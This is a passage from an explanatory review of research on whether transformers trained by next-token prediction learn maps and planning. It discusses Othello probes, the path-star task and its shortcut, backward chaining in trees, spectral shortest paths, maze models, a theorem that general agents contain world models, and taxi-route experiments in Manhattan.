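Linear probes, by contrast, were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares because of the labels chosen for the discs. The model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and with these labels a linear probe is almost perfect. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled examples.

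Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, where players move with a purpose. It predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. The random-move model did better, but it had about 180 times as many games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that random moves teach the board better than purposeful ones.

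The first model represents the board and uses that representation, but it seems to work out the board with many local rules. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to those squares. It is wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the player, and later layers then correct the mistake. Hundreds of other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. The network may also contain a more general procedure that nobody has found.

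These findings are compatible because they concern different steps. The interventions show that the model uses a representation of the board to predict moves, while the neuron findings show how it computes that representation. So a model can have a map without using a compact algorithm to compute it. The map may also be less complete than the high scores suggest. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

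### Accurate prediction and failed planning

*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* used rooms that each had 300 places but only four kinds of observation. Transformers predicted well in these rooms but planned badly. To make the model form a compact state, the researchers added a bottleneck that replaces the transformer's output after each observation with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. The model then has to predict the next observation from this code and the next move. The researchers built a graph of the room by counting which codes follow each other, then ran a standard shortest-path program on it.

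| Model | Next observations correct | Routes improved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% |
| Bottleneck only | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| Bottleneck, also predicting the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Bottleneck, predicting three observations ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The last column gives the share of problems in which the method found a valid route shorter than the original walk. The plain transformer's result partly reflects a poor search method. The researchers had it simulate 100 random continuations and looked for any that reached the goal. Even the successful routes were about 17 times as long as necessary. The three bottleneck models are easier to compare because they all used the same shortest-path program.

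The bottleneck alone made planning worse. If two places have identical neighbours, the same code predicts the next observation equally well at both, so the model merged them. The resulting graph contained false shortcuts between distant parts of the room. Predicting three observations ahead separates such places if their surroundings differ within three moves. In rooms with 12 kinds of observation, where identical neighbours are rarer, a model with four bottlenecks and one-step prediction solved 59 per cent of the problems.

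### Separate links or one coordinate system?

Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, tested small transformers on grids 64 places wide. Half the places were empty, and each of the rest held one of 16 kinds of object. The same kind of object appeared in many places, so seeing it did not identify the place, which makes it much harder to look up a recorded connection. They counted only predictions at revisited places. A standard one-layer transformer was right 46 per cent of the time, and a four-layer one was right 82 per cent of the time. On longer walks across wider and emptier grids, the four-layer model's accuracy fell to 68 per cent.

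Their own architecture, MapFormer, reached about 100 per cent with a single layer. A standard transformer of the type they tested encodes how many tokens apart two observations are. A MapFormer instead encodes how far apart they are in space, by keeping a running total of the moves:

θₜ = ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)

Δ is a learned movement for each token, and ω sets the scale. Training made Δ almost zero for objects and gave opposite moves opposite values. When the walk returns to a place, the sum of the movements returns to its earlier value, so attention can retrieve what was there before. On a two-dimensional grid the model needs two such values per token, and a version with only one scored 66 per cent.

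Both architectures learned by next-token prediction, so the objective rewarded a map equally in both, but the standard models didn't learn one that worked reliably. They were much smaller than the 12-layer model in the grid experiment, and larger ones might do better.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) looked for coordinates in 11 language models with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. Their prompts stated two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a third. A model could store the two stated relationships separately and combine them when it reaches the question. Or it could give each person a location in a shared coordinate system as it reads, so that Carol's location already reflects her relationship to Alice.

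To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used a second prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother, making Carol Alice's sister. They copied the hidden states for the final part of this prompt, including those for Carol's name, into the first. The model should call Carol a sister if those states contained her location relative to Alice, but still call her a granddaughter if they contained only her link to Beth.

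In most of the 14 settings, which also included age comparisons and biological interactions, the answers were consistent with separate links. The main exceptions were family trees, where some answers shifted towards those of the second prompt and a few matched them closely. Qin and colleagues do not know why. With only two links to combine, a model gains little by working out a location in advance. A stored position would save much more work in a walk of 120 steps, but they did not test chains that long.

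## Why can training on correct routes teach a shortcut?

Given a list of a graph's links and the first step of a route, anyone can finish the route by following one link at a time. Choosing the first step may be much harder. A model trained on correct routes can learn to follow links without learning to choose the first step, and it then fails even on the same kind of graphs it was trained on.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task to isolate this problem. Noroozizadeh and colleagues later adapted it. In the original version, each graph has arms of equal length that branch out from a centre. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, followed by the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and the loss is computed only on the route between them. All graphs in an experiment have the same shape, but each has new random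 numbers as node names.

### One hard choice and several easy ones

Take a graph with five arms of four nodes each. Suppose the centre is 7, the goal is 52, and the correct route is

7 → 31 → 4 → 88 → 52

The prompt contains the edges 7 31, 31 4, 4 88 and 88 52, mixed in with the 16 edges of the other arms. Five edges start at 7, so the model needs the goal to choose between them. It can work backwards from the goal, 52. The only edge ending in 52 starts at 88, the only one ending in 88 starts at 4, and the only one ending in 4 starts at 31. This takes three look-ups and no trial and error, but as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out, the model has to do all of it within a single next-token prediction.

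The other nodes are much easier, because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier nodes during training:

| Token to predict | Easiest way to predict it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Copy the centre from the prompt | About 0 |
| 31 | Guess among the five nodes next to the centre | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| 4 | Find the edge that starts at 31 | About 0 |
| 88 | Find the edge that starts at 4 | About 0 |
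| 52 | Copy the goal from the prompt | About 0 |

A model that uses these rules predicts 84 per cent of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing, with an average loss of only 0.46 bits. When it has to produce whole routes by itself, it gets one in five right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Unlike an ordinary heuristic, this shortcut fails even on familiar inputs, because it needs the correct earlier nodes, which the model is given only during training.

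Further training doesn't reduce the remaining 2.32 bits. Cross-entropy changes the weights in proportion to the error in each predicted probability, so a token that the model already predicts with certainty no longer contributes. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first node still provides a training signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is very hard to learn from, because a partly correct method does no better than guessing. If the model gets two of the three look-ups right and the third wrong, it still arrives at an arbitrary node. With ten candidate operations for each of three steps, training would have to search 1,000 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

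They acknowledge an exception to their formal version of this argument. In path-star, every step is the same look-up, so a model with a strong tendency to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try, however long the arm is. The argument therefore explains why the first node could be hard to learn but doesn't prove that it must be.

### Tests of the diagnosis

The experiments used a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large with 36 layers, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Each trained on 200,000 examples of one graph shape. GPT-2 Large gave these results, in per cent:

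| Test | 2 arms of 4 nodes | 2 arms of 19 | 5 arms of 4 | 10 arms of 4 | 20 arms of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: complete routes correct | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Same model, placed on a random arm: follows it to the end | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained only on the first node: first node correct | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Correct answer hidden from the input: routes correct | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
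| Trained to give the route backwards: routes correct | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, accuracy was close to one divided by the number of arms, and the other two models did no better. On most shapes the models eventually fitted their training examples perfectly, so they must have memorised the first nodes of those routes, but this didn't help them on new graphs.

The second row shows a test of whether the model learned the shortcut. The researchers gave it a random neighbour of the centre as the first node of its answer. With the other shapes, the model almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there. With 20 arms it never did, so that result doesn't support the claim that it learned the shortcut. The result is also hard to reconcile with the model getting 3.5 per cent of complete routes right on the same shape, since that requires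 following an arm to the end.

Accuracy stays at chance even when the model is trained on the first node alone, without the easy tokens, so the easy tokens don't cause the failure by distracting the model. Training fails because the easy tokens stop providing a useful signal and the first node doesn't provide enough by itself.

In the most important test, the researchers replaced every answer token in the model's input with the same dummy token, but still trained the model to predict the original route. The model could no longer look up the next node from the previous one, so it had to work out each node from the prompt. GPT-2 Large learned the task almost perfectly on several graph shapes. On the graph with five arms, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. The smaller transformer succeeded only with two arms of four nodes, and Mamba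 never did. Where this method failed, accuracy was usually zero rather than at chance, because the models couldn't fit even the training routes.

Hiding the answer blocks the shortcut, but it also makes predicting the later nodes practice for predicting the first one. Finding 88 takes one look-up back from the goal, finding 4 takes two and finding 31 takes three. The success could come from either change.

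Reversing the route makes the task easy for a different reason. The model can then find each node from the previous one with a single look-up, so it never has to do three in a row before it answers. This shows that the models can learn the backward look-up with ordinary next-token prediction, but the reversed route doesn't require them to plan.

### Compounding errors are a different problem

In path-star, the model never learns to predict the first node. This failure is different from the accumulation of small errors, a common criticism of next-token prediction. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of producing 200 correct tokens in a row. This argument applies to a model that has learned to predict the next token well but fails when it has to continue from its own output.

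Bachmann and Nagarajan separated the two problems by supplying the correct first node and letting the smaller transformer generate the rest. Its accuracy barely fell, even when the arms had about 40 nodes, so compounding errors explain very little of the failure.

They also argue that the two problems need different remedies. A program that notices mistakes and backtracks could correct compounding errors, but they say that nothing added after training can repair a failure to learn. That second claim is too strong for path-star. The model follows any arm reliably, so a program could sample routes until one ends at the goal, which takes five attempts on average with five arms. The program would then be selecting the correct arm, which the model never learned to do. This soon becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. If a route had ten such five-way choices in a row, it would take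 almost ten million attempts on average.

### Is next-token prediction the cause?

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token training rather than the architecture because both transformers and Mamba fail. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure in 11 runs for each of four graph shapes but questioned the explanation. If the first node is hard to learn even without the other nodes, the shortcut can't fully explain the failure. We still need to know why the goal alone is not enough to learn from.

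Frydenlund proved that a decoder-only transformer can do the computation with suitable weights, although the proof doesn't show that training can find them. The model may instead learn a shortcut because shuffling the edges makes the graph too hard to reconstruct. In a decoder, information flows only forwards through the text, so the model needs one rule for when the edge 4 88 comes before 88 52 and another for when it comes after. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, all the runs succeeded. However, the first node is then always a fixed number of positions before the goal, so the model can find it by counting back without following any edges. With shuffled edges, moving the start and goal made no difference.

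*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) provides better evidence. Its experiments used a small eight-layer decoder and generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million in total, so memorising examples would have helped little. Ordinary path-star training still failed in all 40 runs. Frydenlund then changed only the training data and kept next-token prediction with teacher forcing. The table shows how many of five runs got more than 95 per cent of routes right.

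| Change to the training data | 5 arms of 4 nodes | 5 arms of 6 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| List each arm's edges from the centre outwards, mixed with those of other arms | 3 | 0 |
| Choose the goal from anywhere on the arm | 2 | 2 |
| Include graphs with shorter arms | 5 | 0 |
| Let the arms branch | 5 | 3 |

The mixed-length tests also included shorter arms, but a model that guessed on the longest arms could not have passed. With arms of up to four nodes, such a model would have scored at most 80 per cent.

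Listing the edges from the centre outwards helps because the model no longer needs separate rules for different orders. The other three changes give it easier versions of the first choice. If the goal is next to the centre, the first node is the goal. If the goal is one node further out, one backward look-up is enough, and so on. The model can therefore learn the computation one step at a time. Branching arms have a similar effect, because each fork requires the same kind of choice closer to the goal. The models in the branching experiment were trained mostly on branching graphs, with 10 per cent ordinary ones, and tested only on ordinary ones.

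Varying the goals or the arm lengths leaves the Clever Hans shortcut fully available for every node after the first. The models learned the first choice anyway, so learning it doesn't require blocking the shortcut. This suggests that hiding the answer helped mainly by providing intermediate steps. Frydenlund still agrees with part of the original diagnosis, that the shortcut uses up training signal which could have taught those steps.

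Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, found another solution that changes the data. In some training examples, they inserted a copy of a later part of the route before the first choice, between two marker tokens. The copy never included the first node or the goal. They fine-tuned pretrained models on a mixture of these and ordinary examples, with next-token cross-entropy on everything except the opening marker. With five arms of four nodes, accuracy rose from 20 to 100 per cent, even when the model gave the route without first writing a later part of it. With two arms of nine nodes, accuracy stayed near chance without this step, but reached 91 per cent when the model first generated a later part of the route itself.

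The original format also contributes to the difficulty. Frydenlund trained models with goals chosen from anywhere on the arm. With new graphs throughout training, as few node names as possible and the question before the graph, 16 of 20 runs succeeded. With a fixed set of training examples, 100 possible names and the question after the graph, only 3 of 20 succeeded. This may be why Hu and colleagues found that the same change of goals didn't help in their work on belief states.

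### Is the hard part planning?

Frydenlund tested whether choosing an arm is the difficult part by training models to write a list before the route that paired each arm's first node with its last. The list includes every arm, so the model doesn't have to choose one. The models learned which nodes were next to the centre and which were at the ends, but they usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The difficulty was therefore more in following a chain of edges within a single prediction than in choosing between alternatives.

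The difficulty may come from the function itself. Frydenlund reports that Hu and colleagues showed that parity, or whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, can be written as a path-star problem in which the model predicts only the first node. Parity is known to be hard for transformers to learn because changing any single bit changes the answer. In path-star, changing the goal likewise changes the whole route. To test whether this dependence on one token caused the difficulty, Frydenlund put several nodes from the route in the question. That made small graphs learnable, but choosing a single goal at random from the route worked better overall, so the experiment gives the explanation little support.

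Noroozizadeh and colleagues still attribute the failure to optimization under the next-token objective, since more data of the same kind doesn't solve it. That is true of the original data, but Frydenlund's results show that the failure requires both next-token prediction and data that offers only the hardest version of the choice. Changing the loss can also help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved the graph with five arms.

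Path-star therefore proves that next-token prediction can fail to teach a necessary computation even if every training route is correct and the network can perform the computation. Small transformers did learn the same choice with the same loss from different data, but only on small graphs. Path-star therefore doesn't prove that next-token prediction can't teach planning. At five arms of eight nodes, every run failed even with the branching graphs, and Frydenlund reports that none of the methods scaled well.

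It is also unclear how far the problem extends beyond graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would fail to plan plot twists for the same reason, but they did not test this. In a smaller experiment on three-digit addition, a transformer needed fewer examples to learn when the answer was hidden than it did with ordinary training, which suggests a milder version of the problem occurs there. Frydenlund expects more complex tasks to suffer less, because they usually contain easier versions of the same steps.

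In the shortest-route task, for example, routes on a 4×4 grid take between one and six moves, so a model can learn from short routes the steps that longer ones need. Every move after the first also depends on the goal, so a model can't predict all the remaining moves by simple look-up. This may be why Baumgartner and colleagues' route model learned its own task perfectly.

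## Can training on routes produce real search or a map?

Several transformers trained to produce routes to a goal have learned to search, or to represent the whole graph. These results differ from the grid experiment, which suggests that models learn maps from exploration and heuristics from training to reach a goal.

### Working backwards through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find routes in 16-node binary trees, where every node has at most two children. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). After training on 150,000 random trees, the model gave the complete correct route for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

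As in path-star, the easiest way to find the first step is to trace the route back from the goal, because each node has only one parent. Suppose the root is 3, the goal is 5, and the correct route is 3 → 8 → 12 → 5. The model finds the first step like this:

1. Layer 1 copies the first node of each edge to the second, so the hidden state of 12 in the edge "8 12" contains the whole edge. It also copies the goal, 5, to the last token of the prompt.
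2. At that last token, layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies its first node, 12.
3. Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies its first node, 8. This is a child of the root, so the model outputs it.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Each layer after the first can climb one edge, so the method works for goals up to five edges away.

They tested it with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the attention head in layer 4 contributes only the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. The researchers swapped outputs in this way and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

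(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L is the loss, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The result is 1 if the swap leaves the loss unchanged. It was close to 1 for goals up to five edges away, which is good evidence that the heads do what the algorithm requires.

For more distant goals, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial routes at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them to the route from the goal. Patching these tokens after layer 4 had no effect on performance for goals up to four edges away and very little at five, but reduced it considerably for goals farther away.

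The last two layers add a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's children and lowers those of leaves. If the goal is far away, a leaf must be a dead end. On long routes, this is often enough to choose the next node, because the route leaves few of the tree's 16 nodes for side branches. The model therefore searches when the goal is near and partly guesses when it is far away.

The training prompts listed the edges in random order, but the analysis covers only prompts that list them from the leaves up to the root. The researchers' preliminary observations suggest similar mechanisms for other orders. The model also had different tokens for the same node at the start and at the end of an edge, which probably makes the look-ups easier.

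This model learned a computation that models trained on path-star did not, probably because random trees have leaves at many depths, so the easy cases prepare the model for the hard ones, as shorter arms did in Frydenlund's path-star experiments.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in models that write out their intermediate steps. Such a model can write the route from the goal to the root and then reverse it, so it doesn't have to do the whole search in one prediction.

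### Shortest paths from a graph's spectrum

A tree has only one route between two nodes, so a model never has to compare lengths. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find shortest paths in connected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, which can contain loops. They generated about 12 million different graphs and took roughly a million training examples from 80 per cent of them, balancing the path lengths as far as possible. The loss was computed only on the path. Two-layer models reached 99.42 per cent accuracy on new graphs, but one-layer models did not learn the task.

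Cohen and colleagues found no sign of backward chaining. They think that the first layer gives each edge a vector that reflects its location in the graph, and that the second layer uses the distances between these vectors to choose the next step.

The vectors resemble ones that mathematicians compute from a *line graph*, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and connects two of these nodes if the edges meet. Its normalized Laplacian is the matrix

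I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A records which edges meet and D records how many others each edge meets. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give similar numbers to edges that are close together.

For example, take five nodes in a line, A–B–C–D–E. The first useful eigenvector gives these values, up to scale:

| Edge | AB | BC | CD | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |

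The first step from C to E is chosen by comparing the edges at C with the edge at E. The next node is D because CD is closer to DE (0.29) than BC is (1.71). The researchers turned this rule into an ordinary program called Spectral Line Navigation, which repeats the comparison at each node. It found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of the test problems.

Three kinds of evidence link the program to the transformer. In the second layer, some attention heads focus on edges at the current node and others on edges at the goal, the two sets that the program compares. The distances between the model's edge vectors also match the spectral distances fairly closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.83 and 0.93 depending on the number of heads. Finally, the researchers predicted that the hidden states would need more dimensions than a graph has edges. On ten-node graphs, which can have up to 45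 edges, a model with 64 dimensions learned the task but one with 32 did not. The smaller model learned when graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for backward chaining, because the researchers did not change any edge vectors to see whether the chosen path changed. Other algorithms that need a separate direction for each edge would also fail in a model that is too narrow. The similarity score is also limited because, in a decoder, an edge's vector can reflect only the edges listed before it, so it can't match the full spectrum. To get around this, the researchers averaged distances over 100 reshuffled versions of each graph, but the model has to answer from just one.

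The program's accuracy also makes the explanation look better than it is. One eigenvector was enough for about 80 per cent of the graphs, and for the others the researchers increased the number until the program succeeded, which is help the transformer doesn't get. The experiment does show that a model trained only on shortest paths can represent distances across a graph, but the exact algorithm it uses remains uncertain.

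### Changing the map of a maze

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) compares two models that solve mazes. The prompt lists the open connections between squares in random order, then gives a start and a target. One model trained only on mazes without forks, where it mostly has to follow a corridor, and the other on varied mazes with many forks.

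In the model trained with forks, linear probes could decode the walls of the whole maze from a single hidden state, at the token just before the route begins. More than 90 per cent of the probes' predictions were correct, although this includes the outer walls, which are always present. The map became easier to decode at the same stages of training at which the model's performance improved most. The probes found no clear map in the model trained without forks.

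Harder choices may have led to the map, but the second model was also about eight times as large and saw ten times as many training examples. The loss also differed, covering the whole sequence for the model without a clear map and only the route for the model with one. Leaving the description of the world out of the loss therefore doesn't prevent a model from representing that world, so the loss mask is a less convincing explanation for the missing coordinates in the grid route model.

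These probes did not show that the model used the map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that two later models use theirs. Both have six layers and about 19 million weights. One uses learned absolute positions and solves 96.6 per cent of mazes, while the other encodes the distance between tokens and solves 94.3 per cent.

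In both models, attention in the first layer collects the two ends of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. This can separate features in superposition. The model with relative positions had one feature for each connection, while the other model combined a specific feature with a general semicolon feature.

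Spies and colleagues could make a model behave as if a wall had an opening by setting that connection's feature to a high value, or as if an existing opening were closed by setting the feature to zero. They tried this on 200 mazes for each connection and counted how often the route changed accordingly. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. In the model with absolute positions, adding the specific feature worked in 35 per cent of cases, so the feature affects the route but is far from fully controlling it.

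Removing a connection never worked in that model, for a reason unrelated to the map. The test mazes had an extra connection for the researchers to remove, which made the prompts longer than any in training. The model failed on these prompts even without an intervention. It could sometimes use an extra connection if the researchers added it inside the network. The model was limited more by its position vectors than by its ability to use the maze. The same may be true of the grid route model when it receives longer walks.

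The interventions show that the models use a representation of places and connections, so they have a map in a basic sense. But the prompt already lists every connection, and the first layer mainly gathers each one into a single hidden state. This is a much simpler task than working out coordinates from a walk. Spies and colleagues did not explain how later layers turn the connections into a route.

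### A map in the weights

The path-star task becomes learnable when the graph is stored in the model's weights instead of given in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used graphs with up to 10,000 arms and 50,000 nodes, and trained models on the routes to 75 per cent of the ends. Accuracy on the remaining ends reached up to 100 per cent, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 times. Models could predict the first node of these new routes even when the loss covered only the first node of each training route, so they were not relying on the easier later nodes.

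This is surprising if the weights work like a table of edges. In such an *associative memory*, the model scores the link between nodes u and v by

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Each node has an arbitrary vector Φ, and the matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. Finding the first node would then take the same chain of look-ups that models fail to learn when the graph is in the prompt.

A *geometric memory* stores the graph in the arrangement of the vectors themselves. In its simplest form,

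score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Two nodes that are a few steps apart have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. "Geometric" refers to the distances between these vectors, and the graph doesn't need a physical layout. If all the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, the model can choose the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of a long chain of look-ups.

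In the trained models, the first and last nodes of an arm did have more similar vectors than nodes from different arms. When the researchers froze the node vectors to prevent this arrangement, the models failed to learn the first node. This supports the idea that the arrangement makes the task learnable, although freezing the vectors also removes other ways for the model to adapt.

The arrangement also appeared in models that learned only individual edges, a local prediction task with no goal, so training on routes was not necessary to create it. These models could then learn to use this map to find new routes from training examples that gave only the first node.

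It is still unclear why the models don't simply store a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **The task requires a map.** The arrangement appears even if the model only has to memorise edges.
- **The network has no room for a table.** On small graphs, the same architectures could memorise the edges with frozen vectors, so a table was possible.
- **A table is harder to learn.** On a tiny path-star graph, the table formed in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100.
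- **The map is more compact.** For sparse graphs such as path-star, a table is at most twice as complex by the measures they used.

They found a partial explanation in a simpler network that has only node vectors and no layers in between. Its training favours the main eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, which describe the graph's overall shape. These are related to the vectors in the shortest-path experiment, but there the model has to work out a new graph's structure from each prompt. The simple network can't store an ordinary table of edges, so it doesn't explain why a transformer, which can, still develops a map. The experiments cover only path-star and a few other artificial graphs.

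### When does competence require a world model?

A mathematical result seems to contradict the simple rule even more directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. This model gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of a, s and s′.

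The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can observe completely. Every state must be reachable from every other, and there must be at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to a charger, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

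P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P(success)

where δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

The proof recovers P from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent has to return to state s and take action a 100 times, and it can choose either the goal that at most r of these attempts lead to s′ or the goal that more than r do. The two goals require different first actions, so the first action reveals the choice. When r is small, a good agent chooses "more than r". It switches to "at most r" when r passes the number of successes it should expect, so a switch at about 70 means that P is about 0.7.

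Repeating this for all states and actions gives an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. In a grid where the same move from the same position always has the same result, P is always 0 or 1, so the limit is zero. An agent that met the conditions there would reveal the exact layout through its choices.

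The grid route model does not meet these conditions. Reaching a destination counts as one sub-goal, however many moves it takes, so all of the model's goals have depth 1. At that depth, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes needs no world model. Neither result covers a route of several moves to one destination, so the results neither require nor rule out a map.

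Outside its training data, the model never found a seven-move route on 5×5 grids, so δ = 1 for those goals and the formula again gives no limit. The theorem also describes an agent in one fixed environment, whereas the grid model receives a new layout with every prompt.

Even if the theorem applied, it would not show which algorithm the model uses. The route model is perfect on its own task, so we could recover the complete layout by asking it for a route between every pair of places and noting which routes take one move. This would work whether the model stores a map or adds up the recorded moves each time. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

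The proof uses only about n carefully chosen goals, so an agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but a similar method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

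### Variety of goals and graphs

In the theorem, agents need a world model because their goals are varied and have several stages; simply having a goal is not enough. The results for trained models fit a similar distinction between narrow and varied tasks. In the original path-star task, which models fail to learn, the graph's shape and the distance to the goal never change during training. The grid route model trained on routes of different lengths, but always on a 4×4 grid. By contrast, the models that learned to search trees or represent distances between edges had to handle many different graphs, with goals both near and far.

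These comparisons between studies can't prove that variety caused the difference in results, since the models also differ in size, architecture and prompt format. Frydenlund's path-star experiments are better evidence because only the training data changed, and varying the goals or the graphs made the task learnable.

Training on varied examples within a range of sizes also doesn't guarantee success outside that range. Brinkmann and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues tested their models on new graphs of familiar sizes, and the grid route model is perfect at familiar sizes too. Even a model with a readable map can fail on larger worlds. The model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained on varied mazes gave exactly the right route in 82 per cent of forked 6×6 mazes, but only 29 per cent of 7×7 ones. So the grid route model's failures on 5×5 grids don't show that it has no map of the 4×4 grids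 it was trained on.

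## How much depends on the data when the loss stays the same?

The two models in the grid experiment differed in their task and loss mask as well as their data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using next-token prediction and the same format each time, but generated the routes in three ways. They concluded that none of the models had a coherent map of the city, although almost every turn the models predicted was legal. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same models' internals and found an accurate map in the model trained on random walks, but not in the two trained on more direct routes.

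### Three sets of taxi rides

The street map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 connections between them. Each training sequence names an origin and a destination, lists the moves as compass directions, and closes with an end token:

origin, destination, N, NE, E, …, end

The sequence never names the junctions along the way, so the model has to work out where the taxi is.

For the shortest routes, Vafa and colleagues took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and computed the shortest path between them. For the noisy version, they lengthened the streets at random, as traffic might, and recomputed the paths with 50 different sets of street lengths. A random walk starts at any junction and takes a random street at each step. It stops after 3 to 100 steps, and the junction it has reached becomes the destination.

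| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Weights in the model | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Passes through the data | Until it overfitted | 5 | 1 |

The researchers tried both model sizes on each data set and kept the one that predicted held-out rides best.

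Even the random walks state a destination and then reach it, and this affects what the best prediction is. If the taxi is at a known junction and the walk will end at D, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next junction is v:

P(v | ends at D) = P(v) × P(ends at D | v) / P(ends at D)

Streets that lead towards D are therefore somewhat more likely than the others, and a model can lower its loss by learning which direction D is in. The effect is small, since a typical walk of about 50 moves ends only 9 moves from where it began. But in the Manhattan comparison, the wandering routes have a stated goal just as the direct ones do.

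### Legal turns and an impossible map

In the legal-turn test, Vafa and colleagues checked whether the model's most probable direction at each step of the test rides was a real street. All three models passed nearly 100 per cent of the time. The shortest-route model also gave the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. That result is slightly less impressive because the city has about 21 million ordered pairs of junctions and the training set covers about one in seven, so many new pairs will be close to a training pair with almost the same route.

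A high score for legal moves can also be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs. A model that chooses columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal because columns are so rarely full. In Manhattan, a random compass direction is legal only about a quarter of the time, but many junctions allow the same turns, so a model can fail to distinguish two of them and still choose a legal direction.

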